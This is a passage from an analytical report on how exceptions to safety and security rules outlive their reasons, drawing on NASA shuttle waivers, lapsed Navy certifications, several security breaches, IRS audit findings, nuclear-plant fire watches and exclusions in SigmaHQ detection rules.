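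NASA's purge of waivers is strong evidence that exceptions outlive their reasons, because thousands of the waivers were for parts that no longer flew or were obsolete in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence that the waivers were dangerous, since removing a waiver for a part that is no longer on the shuttle doesn't directly make any flight safer. Kelly's article opens with the announcement that the shuttles will fly with 90% fewer known problems, but much of that reduction was in paperwork.

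Unimportant waivers can still do harm indirectly. After an engine malfunction nearly caused a disaster in 1999, an outside team warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, hid the risks of a launch from the managers accepting them. A manager with 6,000 waivers to consider may well sign without reading them, and would have a better chance of finding the ones that matter among 500.

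It is unclear whether waivers accumulated steadily. Florida Today found twice as many critical waivers in 2003 as at the time of the Challenger accident. But according to Kelly, most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated back to an earlier purge that followed Challenger. NASA redid its whole analysis of possible failures at that time, and by looking more closely at the shuttle it may have found more flaws that needed waivers. The total could therefore have jumped once in the late 1980s and then barely changed. That would mean NASA very rarely removed waivers, but not necessarily that it granted new ones at a high rate.

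### Navy ships with lapsed certifications

In 2017, four US Navy ships had serious accidents at sea. Seventeen sailors died in two of the accidents, the collisions of the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, both based in Japan.

A Navy crew earns separate certifications for skills such as seamanship, damage control and air warfare, and has to train and qualify again when they expire. By June 2017, 37% of the certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, up from 7% in January 2015, according to *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), a statement to the Senate from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. These made up about a quarter of all the certifications the crews were supposed to hold.

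A form of waiver called a Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plan allowed the ships to keep sailing. Each plan was meant to set out the risk and what the crew would do to reduce it. The U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019) acknowledges that many ships at sea were operating under these plans without the equipment and training that Navy instructions and good seamanship required.

The crews had little chance to catch up on training. Pendleton found that the planned schedule of a cruiser or destroyer based in the United States set aside 26% of its time for training. The schedule of a ship based in Japan set aside none, with 67% for deployment and 33% for maintenance. Navy staff said these crews trained "on the margins". The Navy reported in 2015 that it had drawn up better schedules, but in August 2017 it was still reviewing those for the ships in Japan.

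The Navy's plans differed from the shuttle's obsolete waivers because the reason for the plans never went away. Each plan existed because the crew had had no time to train, and the Navy's own schedule kept causing that problem. A strict reviewer could have examined every plan on its merits and still had to choose between renewing it and keeping a warship in port.

### How far the lapse rate fell

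The Navy cancelled all the plans in October 2017. Since then, any operation outside the surface force's rules has required notice to a four-star admiral. *Navy and Marine Corps* (Pendleton, 2018) describes a stricter control, which requires several high-level approvals before a ship can sail uncertified.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted expired certifications, but the most quoted result, from the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, gives the figures as shares of ships. The newspaper reported that about 41% of the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were operating with expired certifications in September 2017, and 3% in November 2018. The share of certifications that have expired doesn't show how many ships are affected. If ten ships hold twenty certifications each, 82 expired certifications make 41%, whether five ships have nearly all the expired ones or every ship has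 about eight.

The figure of less than 3% also covers only ships in operational status, which leaves out those that were not ready to sail anyway. Across all the cruisers and destroyers in Japan, the share of expired certifications fell from 41% to 9% in fourteen months, which is still a large improvement.

It would be a mistake to credit all of it to the tougher waiver rule, because the Navy changed a great deal else in the same period:

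- It inspected all 18 of its ships based in Japan and immediately sidelined three for training and maintenance.
- It set up a new command in Japan to manage maintenance and certify crews.
- It increased dedicated maintenance time by 30% and scheduled training after every maintenance period.
- It gave ships based overseas priority for sailors, and cut 63 inspections and visits across the fleet to free up crews' time.

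Pendleton credited the resources the Navy had put into the Afloat Training Group, whose staff train and certify crews. Cancelling waivers can force commanders to find time for training, but without the instructors and new schedules it would probably have kept more ships in port or created quiet pressure to certify crews who weren't ready. The Navy made all the changes together, so its figures can't separate their effects.

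Pendleton warned that the extra training was keeping crews very busy. Sailors on two ships in Japan told his team in November 2018 that they were still working 100-hour weeks. Exhaustion had been one of the suspected causes of the collisions, so the Navy may have reduced one risk while leaving another in place.

It is uncertain whether the lapsed certifications caused the collisions. Three of the four accidents in 2017 involved ships based at Yokosuka, Japan, where only 13 of the Navy's 277 ships were based, and inquiries after the collisions listed poor training among the causes. But ships based in Japan also spent far more of their time deployed, and ships based overseas were deteriorating faster than those at home. Both factors would raise the risk of an accident even if every certification were up to date.

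### Waivers that never reach an inquiry

All six shuttle flights that Mulloy cleared returned safely, but that could easily have been luck, since six safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. If the field joint had also held in January 1986, hardly anyone outside Marshall would have heard of the launch constraint. Even the Commission nearly missed it. Its investigators learned of the constraint only after the public hearings, when an interview at Thiokol led them to an internal report that mentioned Marshall's tracking number for the problem.

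An investigator who works backwards from a disaster will usually find a waiver, but this proves little where waivers are common. In 2003, 77% of the shuttle's 4,222 critical items had waivers. The same problem applies to expired certifications in the Navy. If a destroyer's crew needed ten certifications, and each had an independent 37% chance of having expired, there would be a 99% chance that at least one had. Lapses probably cluster on certain ships, which would lower that figure, but an expired certification on a ship that had just been in a collision would still be unremarkable.

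Testing whether waivers raise the risk would require comparing waived items with similar items that met the rule, across all flights, including those on which nothing went wrong. The Columbia board came closest because it counted the waivers in force, but its count doesn't show how often the waived parts failed. Suppose that over some period 30 of the 3,233 waived items had failed, along with 10 of the 989 others. The failure rates would be 0.9% and 1.0%, and the waivers would look harmless as a group. An inquiry into any of those 30 failures would still find a signed waiver and a missed chance to fix the part.

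## Security investigations: exceptions found after a breach or exposure

Investigators of security failures also find departures from rules, but often without a signed waiver like those at NASA. Sometimes an official approved the departure. Sometimes a permission expired, or a temporary measure went on too long, and nobody acted. In other cases, nobody with authority agreed to the departure.

Approved exceptions, lapsed exceptions and unapproved departures from policy call for different remedies. For an approved exception, the organization has to ask whether the official should have agreed to it. For a lapsed one, it has to make sure that an end date triggers some action. Unapproved departures aren't in the exception register, so someone has to look for them elsewhere.

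| Departure | How long it lasted | Type | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft stopped replacing old signing keys | 2021 to June 2023 | Lapsed | Theft of US officials' email |
| The Office of Personnel Management ran systems without valid security authorization | Fiscal 2014 to at least fiscal 2016 | Lapsed, then approved in bulk | Theft of millions of personnel records, but the link is unclear |
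| US agencies used a Microsoft cloud service that reviewers could not vouch for | April 2020 to December 2024, then authorized with conditions | Approved | None known |
| Engineers in China maintained Pentagon cloud systems | About 2016 to 2025 | Probably unapproved | None known |
| Change Healthcare ran a remote-access portal without a second login step | Unknown | Unclear | Ransomware and theft of health data |

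### A pause that nobody ended

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of the US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and hundreds of other people. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces their access to a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital token and signs it with a secret key so that its other servers can tell the token is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and open accounts without a password.

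Companies replace signing keys so that a stolen one eventually stops working. Microsoft replaced the keys for its consumer accounts manually and infrequently. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but that year it linked a major cloud outage to the manual process and stopped replacing the keys altogether. It intended to automate the process, as it already had for business accounts, but had not done so by the time of the attack. It also had no automatic alert to tell staff when a key was getting old.

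An administrator who leaves an unused port open for fear of an outage makes a similar choice. Microsoft had just had the outage, while the theft of a key was still hypothetical. Some people at Microsoft knew about the pause because it was deliberate, but without an alert, nothing prompted them to revisit it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys, finished the automation and set up alerts. That is right about this key, but the attack might still have succeeded. Microsoft doesn't know how or when the hackers got the key. Its leading theory involves an engineer's account that the hackers used to enter its corporate network between April and August 2021, after the key's planned retirement date. If Microsoft had replaced the key on time, the hackers might have stolen its successor. The 2016 key had a planned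 life of about five years, so a successor on the same schedule could still have worked in 2023. Automatic monthly replacement, which the Board gives as an example of good practice, would have protected Microsoft far better than keeping to the old schedule.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business email service accepted it too. Without that flaw, the hackers could not have used the key to enter the State Department's mailboxes.

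### Warnings without consequences

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, had repeated warnings from its inspector general. Every federal information system must have a valid authorization, which an agency grants after thoroughly checking the system's security. OPM was supposed to repeat this process every three years.

In fiscal 2014, 11 of OPM's 47 major systems had no valid authorization, according to congressional testimony by the official in charge of the inspector general's audits (Esser, 2015, *Statement of Michael R. Esser*). Two of the 11 belonged to the office that ran background checks for security clearances. Another two hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself.

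Esser blamed the delays largely on a lack of consequences. The office that owned a system had to pay for its authorization but faced no penalty if it didn't. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down systems without a valid authorization, but OPM shut down none of them. The inspector general's own office co-owned one of the 11 systems and had also let its authorization lapse.

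In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer issued a memo extending every authorization that had expired or was due to expire by September 2016. The memo covered up to 23 systems and turned the lapses into approved exceptions. The justification was that OPM was building a new network, and every system would need a new authorization once it moved there. But the move was at least five years from completion, long enough for nearly two full rounds of authorizations.

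The chief information officer's staff described the extension as a risk-based decision. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) rejected that description because nobody had assessed the risks, and called the extension "the core of the problem". OPM later lifted the freeze on new authorizations, but at least 18 major systems still had no valid authorization at the end of fiscal 2016, according to an extract from the next audit on the website beSpacific. The House Oversight Committee found that OPM's leaders had failed to heed repeated recommendations from the inspector general.

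Meanwhile, OPM suffered one of the largest recorded thefts of government data. It learned of a breach in March 2014, and the attackers eventually took the personnel files of at least 4.2 million people, background-check files on 21.5 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million, eWeek reported. The mass extension can't have caused the theft, because OPM froze authorizations in response to its breaches. The earlier lapses may have contributed. The inspector general's office said the authorization process almost always turns up significant problems, which OPM could then have fixed. But it acknowledged that a missing authorization doesn't by itself make a system insecure, and that even the most advanced network might not have stopped this attack. The House committee disagreed and called the breach preventable.

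OPM was breaking another rule that may have mattered more. From the start of fiscal 2012, federal systems were supposed to require a government identity card at login, so that an attacker would need more than a stolen password. By the end of fiscal 2014, most of OPM's workstations required the card for network access, but none of its 47 major applications did.

### Approved because it was already in use

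Approval is supposed to come before use, but in 2026 the investigative news organization ProPublica reported on a case where it came almost five years later. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies. In April 2020 it began reviewing GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department had already reviewed and approved the service for its own use, and other agencies could use it while FedRAMP's review continued.

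FedRAMP requires cloud providers to encrypt data as it travels between servers. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where this happened in GCC High, starting with email, and never got the detail they wanted. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, the program ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. That team examined only two of GCC High's many services and reported that it was not confident it could assess the system's overall security.

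FedRAMP authorized the service anyway on 26 December 2024. An internal summary explained that refusal would affect agencies already using it. The authorization came with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The authorization worked much like an exception, since FedRAMP accepted the service without the evidence it normally wanted.

Microsoft disputes part of this account. It says it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions, and its representative in the talks said there was no standard for how to draw the diagrams. But FedRAMP's own reviewers did not think they had enough information to judge the risk.

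The reviewers knew what was missing and wrote it down, so better paperwork would not have solved this problem. They could no longer refuse in practice because several departments had come to depend on the service. A team that gets its firewall port opened before filling in the form has a similar advantage. If FedRAMP had barred new agencies from joining during the review, a refusal in 2023 would have disrupted fewer agencies, but some would have waited longer for a service that the Justice Department considered an improvement on the government's old data centres.

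ProPublica did not link any breach to this authorization. The hackers who stole officials' email in 2023 got into GCC, a cheaper version that FedRAMP had already authorized. A completed review therefore doesn't guarantee safety, so it is harder to say how much risk the unfinished review added.

### Approval of a plan that left out the problem

The Pentagon requires people who work with its most sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, some of which held data that directly supports military operations. Microsoft got around the rule by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who met the engineers on video calls and entered their commands for them.

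The escort was a weak compensating control because many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of these interactions a month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable. US government guidelines for on-site maintenance say escorts should be technically qualified. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement said that if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Microsoft said it trained the escorts and had other safeguards, including internal review of requests. Another former employee pointed to logs of activity on the system.

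Many people at Microsoft and its contractors knew about the arrangement. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed it before it began, and one escort was still raising concerns in April 2025. Some Pentagon officials also knew that Microsoft had a foreign workforce, since the company devised the escorts to satisfy their concerns about it. But John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of the arrangement. A former contractor complained to a Pentagon hotline in 2024. The inspector general of the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's IT agency, passed the complaint to management and closed the case.

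Microsoft says it disclosed the practice and the government approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the agency accepted in 2025. The plan described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. An official who accepted that wording agreed to supervised access by people without background checks, but not to engineers in China working on military systems. Unless someone at the agency knew more than the plan disclosed, nobody in the government had approved an exception to the citizenship rule.

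An engineer in China may have misused this access, but no investigation has shown it. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems after the first article. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. It had already said it might accept escorted engineers from some other countries if they could only view the systems. An unapproved practice might therefore return as a narrower, approved exception, with an official who knows what it covers.

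### A server that could fit any of the three types

The missing protection contributed most directly to the breach at Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second form of identification, such as a code from a phone. They encrypted the company's systems nine days later, according to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), given by the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group. Witty estimated at a House hearing that the criminals had stolen the health and personal data of "maybe a third" of Americans, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's summary, *What We Learned*.

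A second login step would probably have blocked this way in, but the criminals might have found another. Its absence also does not explain the scale of the damage. In a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2024), its chairman, Ron Wyden, argued that access to one server should never have forced the company to rebuild its systems from scratch.

It is unclear whether anyone had approved leaving the server without a second login step. UnitedHealth had bought Change in late 2022 and was still upgrading its older technology. Witty told a House committee that in certain situations older systems might have other security controls to compensate, which Wyden took to mean that the company had waived its own policy for them. But Witty wrote in *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* that both companies' policies required a second login step for applications that outsiders could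 reach. He had also said at the House hearing that UnitedHealth was still investigating why this server didn't have one. In October, Wyden (2024) was still asking whether auditors had ever checked the server.

Someone at UnitedHealth may have granted an exception for the server, in which case the company would need to reconsider how it grants them. If the company had planned an upgrade that nobody finished, it would need to enforce its deadlines. If nobody had noticed the server, it would need to scan for every portal that outsiders can reach and test how each one handles logins. A complete exception register would at least have shown whether anyone had given permission.

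### Why these cases can't give a rate

As with the shuttle and Navy inquiries, these cases show that exceptions can do serious harm, but not how often they do. Suppose, for illustration, that organizations have a million standing exceptions in total, and inquiries over ten years tie five of those to a serious breach each. That would be one breach a year for every two million exceptions. But if only one harmful exception in a thousand leads to a public inquiry, the true rate is one a year for every 2,000. Nobody knows either the total number of exceptions or the share of harmful ones that become public, so five cases are compatible with almost any rate.

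The Cyber Safety Review Board did better than most inquiries because it also talked to Microsoft's competitors. It found that Google, for example, had automated key replacement where possible, and that other large cloud companies had protections against stolen keys that Microsoft lacked. This is good evidence that Microsoft could have done more. But the Board compared the companies' protections and did not count their exceptions, so the competitors may also have had forgotten pauses.

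Microsoft is also involved in three of the five cases. This may be partly because of its security culture, which the Board called inadequate. But governments depend on Microsoft so heavily that its failures lead to official inquiries, and ProPublica has investigated the company repeatedly. A smaller supplier with worse security practices could easily escape attention.

The mix of types is not representative either. An approved exception leaves documents that investigators can find, but an unapproved one may leave only a badly configured server, and the people responsible have reason to keep quiet about it. Unapproved exceptions could therefore be much more common than they are in these five cases.

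## Audits: what inspectors found in exception records

Auditors can examine an organization's exceptions before anything has gone wrong. They ask for the register, pick some entries and request the paperwork behind them. Audits therefore cover ordinary exceptions that never led to a breach or an accident, which inquiries rarely do.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In 2014 it examined the agency's security exception process, and has returned to the subject several times since.

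### The IRS register in 2014

The IRS calls an exception to its security policy a "risk-based decision". Its policy allowed one only if meeting the requirement was technically or operationally impossible, or was not cost-effective. Only the senior official accountable for a system, or that official's representative, could approve one. Each exception expired after a year, and staff had to renew it or address the weakness before then.

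TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security* (2014) looked for the reasons behind recent exceptions rated moderate or high risk. The exception register was a spreadsheet of about ten columns that gave the missing control and the date of acceptance, but no cost estimates, detailed technical case or links to other documents. The auditors asked the cybersecurity office for the source documents, with limited success, and then asked the approving officials and their security staff. Most sent a copy of the system's security plan, which can run to several hundred pages and lists exceptions in a single table without reasons. Only one official supplied any cost estimate or technical justification.

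On one platform, the official had waived 27 security controls. The platform lacked secure communications, could not detect unauthorized changes to its software and data, and could not uniquely identify its users. Together, these gaps meant that an intruder who altered data might leave no sign of the change or of who made it.

Cybersecurity executives told the auditors that they were briefed on every exception and knew all the risks in systems already in use. But they did not know why officials had accepted those risks, whether there were alternatives, or what the alternatives would cost. Nobody checked that each exception was based on one of the two permitted grounds.

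Missing paperwork weakens the one-year limit. If the first approver recorded that an upgrade would cost $2 million, next year's reviewer can ask for a new quote. If no reason was recorded, the reviewer has to repeat the whole analysis or assume that someone did it properly the first time. The exceptions may still have been justified, since an official may have had an excellent reason and never written it down.

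TIGTA did not measure how long the exceptions lasted or how many had passed their one-year limit. It could have estimated their ages from the dates in the register, but almost no reasons were on file, so it could not have determined how many exceptions had continued after the reasons for them no longer applied. The register also undercounted exceptions because it omitted systems still in development and those the IRS did not class as major.

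TIGTA recommended that staff complete a detailed template for every exception, which some were already doing, and keep the details in one place. It also wanted quarterly reviews. The IRS agreed to the recommendations but settled on reviews every six months.

### Weaknesses with no exception on file

In later audits, TIGTA instead started with existing weaknesses and checked whether anyone had recorded an exception or a repair plan for them. IRS policy required one or the other when staff could not fix a flaw. The time allowed for a fix ranged from 15 days for critical flaws on certain internet-facing systems to 180 days for minor ones.

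| Date of report | What the auditors checked | Number without the required record |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 29 of the top 100 open weaknesses | 20 |
| December 2021 | 73 devices left out of vulnerability scans | 71 |
| June 2024 | 939 pieces of software that were unauthorized, or near or past retirement | 936 |
| September 2025 | Overdue weaknesses on one platform | None |

The first two results come from TIGTA's *Vulnerability Scanning and Remediation Processes Need Improvement* (2021). The auditors chose the weaknesses that affected the most devices, so the 69% without a record is not an estimate for the whole agency. But such widespread weaknesses should have been the hardest to overlook.

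The 73 devices were on a list of exceptions to vulnerability scanning, the automated search for known flaws. Under existing guidance, staff were supposed to review the list periodically. By July 2021, while the audit was under way, the IRS had taken steps to put the devices back into its scans. That would have been difficult if most had a strong technical reason to be left out, so many had probably stayed on the list through neglect.

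The IRS also had a group that was supposed to oversee repairs to all weaknesses but oversaw only the high-priority ones. During the audit, the agency rewrote the group's charter to cover only those and did not assign the rest to anyone else. The group then complied with its charter, but oversight had not improved.

After an earlier audit raised the old software, the IRS set up a site for recording the risks of running outdated versions and marked the problem as solved in September 2021. TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024) reports exceptions for only three of the 939 items on a list from March 2024. Some of the 939 were still within two years of their retirement date, so not all of them were out of date, but policy required a recorded decision to keep using outdated software.

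The IRS did produce another 28 exception forms, all for software no longer running on its network. Like NASA's waivers for parts that no longer flew, these were probably obsolete, although some may have expired by then.

Two IRS offices each kept a different type of exception form. No central database matched either type to the software it covered, ten years after TIGTA had recommended keeping the details of exceptions in one place. The IRS did generally respond to its auditors, though, and 16 of the 20 corrective actions that TIGTA checked in 2024 had worked.

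The most recent result is better. TIGTA (2025) found that staff had written a repair plan or recorded an exception for the overdue weaknesses on the platform it examined. But the weaknesses were still there, and results from one platform can't show that the whole agency has improved.

### Three years of reduced scanning

TIGTA had urged the IRS since 2011 to scan its databases for flaws, and the agency began using its scanning tool in March 2016. Two years later, IRS executives cut back the monthly scans. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Improve Its Database Vulnerability Scanning and Patching Controls* (2022) describes what followed.

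The IRS didn't follow its procedure for an exception, and its written policy still required full scanning. It announced the cut in database scanning only after TIGTA started its review in November 2020, which by TIGTA's count was three years after the cut was made. An executive signed a memorandum describing the new approach in February 2021. Two months later, during the audit, the agency began to scan more databases again. TIGTA blacked out the number of unscanned databases in the published report, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap was.

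The IRS explained that it could not fix the flaws in all its databases in time. A scan protects nothing if nobody acts on the results, but a team that can fix only a tenth of its flaws still needs a full list to find the worst tenth. Cutting the scans also reduced the number of known flaws that would need a repair plan or an exception. As with the SigmaHQ exclusions, departing from the rule removed the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider the departure.

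IRS staff had known since 2014 that the scanning tool was incompatible with the access-control software on the agency's mainframes, the large central computers it counts among its most valuable systems. They did not write an exception until January 2021, again after the audit had begun, and TIGTA concluded that the justification did not meet the agency's own criteria. The IRS had known since 2019 of a commercial add-on that could scan these machines, so incompatibility was a poor reason to skip the scans by the time staff wrote the exception.

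The IRS accepted all seven of TIGTA's recommendations but objected to parts of the report. For example, it said the auditors had judged late software updates using a tool that does not separate security flaws from other faults. TIGTA replied that the IRS had supplied the tool's report when asked for its critical database flaws. This dispute was about updates and does not affect the account of the cut in scanning.

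### Eight people and 1,800 repair plans

Staffing explains part of the IRS's trouble. TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023) examines how the agency handles its repair plans. The team managing these plans shrank from 16 people in 2016 to eight in 2022, with 1,800 plans active, according to Nextgov's *IRS must speed up efforts to resolve IT security weaknesses* (2023). The team also had no formal way to escalate a plan that broke the rules.

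That is 225 plans per person. Someone who spent all 1,800 working hours a year on these plans could give each one eight hours. In that time a reviewer can check that a plan has an owner and a date, but will struggle to tell whether an engineer's reason for a delay still holds.

TIGTA found that the IRS had failed to review nearly 75% of its security weaknesses on time, partly because it lacked staff, according to MeriTalk's *TIGTA Clobbers IRS for Slow Work on Security Weaknesses*. GAO independently found that the IRS also did not consistently write repair plans on time (*IRS Financial Reporting*, 2024).

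The number of exceptions in force levels off only if removals grow along with it, but a small review team that stays the same size may be able to close only a fixed number each year. If the team can close 400 a year and other staff open 500, the total grows by 100 every year.

### Fire watches in place of repairs

GAO has also audited exceptions to fire-safety rules at US nuclear plants, and it returned four years later to see what had changed.

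In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to test for air leaks, set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables, and kept operators from monitoring the reactor normally. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued rules to ensure that a fire would leave at least one working set of the cables and equipment needed to shut a reactor down. A plant could comply, for instance, by separating two sets with a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours.

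Many existing reactors could not meet the rules, so the NRC exempted those that could show equivalent protection. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) reports more than 900 exemptions by 2001, or about nine for each of the country's 104 reactors. This is weak evidence that temporary exceptions become permanent, because the NRC granted these exemptions on the basis of other protection, not to allow time for a repair. The total also doesn't seem to have grown much. GAO still reported more than 900 in 2012, although that round figure could hide dozens of new exemptions.

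The number of exemptions is a poor guide to how far plants departed from the rules. At one site, 15 exemptions covered 584 "manual actions", such as sending a worker to stop a malfunctioning pump by hand during a fire. After regular fire inspections began in 2000, inspectors found other plants relying on manual actions without exemptions. Some plant officials said NRC staff had approved the actions verbally. Others had copied actions the NRC had approved in similar situations.

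Plants also used temporary measures that needed no prior approval. If a fire barrier was faulty, the plant could post a fire watch, in which workers stand guard or patrol the area until someone repairs the barrier. The NRC expected prompt repairs but set no deadline. At one plant GAO visited, staff had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. GAO visited only 10 of the 65 sites and did not choose them at random, so it couldn't say how common such long delays were.

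Plants sometimes had a good reason to wait, because managers didn't know which fire-resistant cable wrap would pass testing. Many fire watches began after one widely used wrap failed tests. A second product then came into doubt, and the NRC took more than ten years to finish testing it and tell plants to act.

A compensating control can also weaken while it is in place. In 1995, NRC inspectors at the Waterford plant found that workers had rewritten the definition of a continuous fire watch. The plant had a patrol check the area every 15 to 20 minutes instead of keeping someone there at all times.

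The NRC had no national list of these measures. Its inspectors at each plant knew which ones were in place there, but headquarters rarely saw that information. The agency stopped tracking exemptions in 2001 because plants were requesting fewer of them, and some of the records were on microfiche.

GAO recommended a central database and a limit on how long temporary measures could last. The NRC finished a database of exemptions in December 2009, according to GAO, but refused to set a limit. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) describes the database as an online document that points to the records of approved exemptions. The database would help an inspector confirm an exemption, but would not show which plants had relied on fire watches for years.

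The NRC started working with an industry research institute to collect figures on temporary measures more than 18 months old at plants that stayed under the 1980 rules. The number of plant areas with such measures rose between June and December 2011. Officials thought this was because plants were working on the risk, known since the late 1990s, that a fire could cause several short circuits at once, but they had not analysed the data to check. They had expected the number to fall after a November 2012 deadline for that work, but in August they told GAO they were no longer sure. Five of the six plants under the 1980 rules that GAO contacted said they were using temporary measures while they worked on the short-circuit problem, so that work may explain part of the rise.

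### The NRC's case against a time limit

In an April 2009 letter to Congress, the NRC argued that adequate temporary measures give comparable protection "regardless of how long those compensatory measures are employed". Plants have several layers of defence against fire, so a fault in one does not leave a reactor unprotected. Inspectors review each plant's list of faults every day and test a sample of the temporary measures.

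In *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, listed a dozen reactors that met neither the 1980 rules nor a newer alternative. In 2017, it and another group petitioned the NRC to set a maximum duration for compensatory measures. The NRC refused in *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* (2020). It acknowledged that some measures had lasted a long time but denied that this raised a safety concern. Most of the long-running ones, it said, covered problems on which it had agreed to hold off enforcement, or plants that were switching to the newer rules. Both kinds of case had deadlines, and the NRC would consider enforcement against plants that missed them.

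If a fire watch protects as well as a sound barrier, the NRC is right that its duration doesn't matter. But NRC officials had told GAO that they preferred physical barriers because barriers are more reliable than people. If a fire watch is even slightly less protective, five years of it carry about 260 times the extra risk of one week, so a substitute that is sensible for a week may be a poor choice for five years.

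The plants' safety record gives the NRC some support. The plants reported 125 fires from 1995 through 2007, and none threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a fire would do so is therefore about 2.4%. But most of the fires were away from the equipment needed for shutdown or broke out when the reactor was already off. Few can have tested a fire watch that was replacing a barrier, so the record is much weaker evidence about those watches.

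The newer rules, which the NRC introduced in 2004, let a plant calculate where a fire would be most dangerous and concentrate its protection there. One site with two reactors expected to drop more than 1,200 manual actions this way. Some plants made physical improvements when they switched, and one was building a separate facility for shutting down its reactors. Elsewhere, an exemption might end only because the new calculation showed that the old requirement was unnecessary. That can be a good reason to end it, but it means the number of exemptions can fall without anyone making repairs.

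### Why repeated audits don't give a removal rate

TIGTA's audits of the IRS span more than a decade, but their findings can't be read as a trend. The share of items without a record was 69% for the weaknesses in 2021 and 99.7% for the software in 2024, but these are different kinds of items, so the figures don't show that record-keeping got worse. Auditors also tend to look where they expect problems. In the 2024 audit, TIGTA chose 20 of 270 corrective actions because it considered them higher risk.

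Auditors would have to follow the same exceptions over time to measure a removal rate. They could have kept a copy of the 2014 spreadsheet and checked a year later which entries were still in force, which had been renewed, and which had ended because someone fixed the weakness. Five such checks would have shown whether the one-year limit kept exceptions temporary.

Audits also affect what auditors find. During TIGTA's audits, IRS staff restored devices to the scans, announced a cut they had made years earlier, and wrote the missing mainframe exception. Without an audit, all three problems might have continued unnoticed for much longer.

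Audits can increase the number of exceptions, because auditors often ask for one where none is on file. Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management* reports that TIGTA, in an audit of system logs, recommended that the IRS create a new risk-based decision. If the IRS wrote a separate exception for each of the 936 pieces of software that lacked one, it would add 936 exceptions to its records without changing its network.

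## Counting exceptions in code and configuration histories

Auditors rarely follow individual exceptions from start to finish, but software teams keep records that make this possible. Their version control systems save every change to a file, along with its date and author. If an exception is a line in one of these files, the history shows when someone added it and when, if ever, someone deleted it.

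An exception register contains only what people entered in it. A version history also contains exceptions that nobody asked permission for and nobody remembers, and the many that never caused trouble. The main weakness of a version history is that it seldom shows whether the reason for an exception still holds.

### How an exclusion silences a detection rule

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran produced the most detailed study of this kind in August 2026, using SigmaHQ's public collection of detection rules, which search computer logs for signs of attack. One rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the Defender antivirus program. But Defender deletes and recreates its own tasks during upgrades, so every upgrade set off a false alarm. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion, and the rule now raises no alert if the account's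 name ends in a dollar sign, which in Windows means the account belongs to the computer itself and not to a person.

The fix was sensible, and the maintainer wrote the reason next to it. But an intruder who controls the computer's own account can now switch off Defender's tasks without triggering this rule. The file sets no date or condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

Exclusions added to an existing list are even easier to overlook. Another rule detects programs that read the part of memory where Windows keeps login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added one more program to its list of programs to ignore, a single-line change that left the rule's structure unchanged. About 31% of the exclusions in the study were of this kind, and a method that compares only the structure of successive versions would miss them.

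### Five additions for every withdrawal

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traces the history of SigmaHQ's rules from December 2016 to April 2026. It reports 8,234 changes to what the rules search for, excluding changes to formatting and descriptions.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program that compares each rule before and after a change. It counts the exclusions, the items on their lists, and the conditions that make the rule raise an alert. It records a new exclusion if the exclusions have grown and the alert conditions have not. Maintainers sometimes extend a rule to a new type of event and add an exclusion to limit the noise. The second requirement leaves out these changes because the rule then catches more than before.

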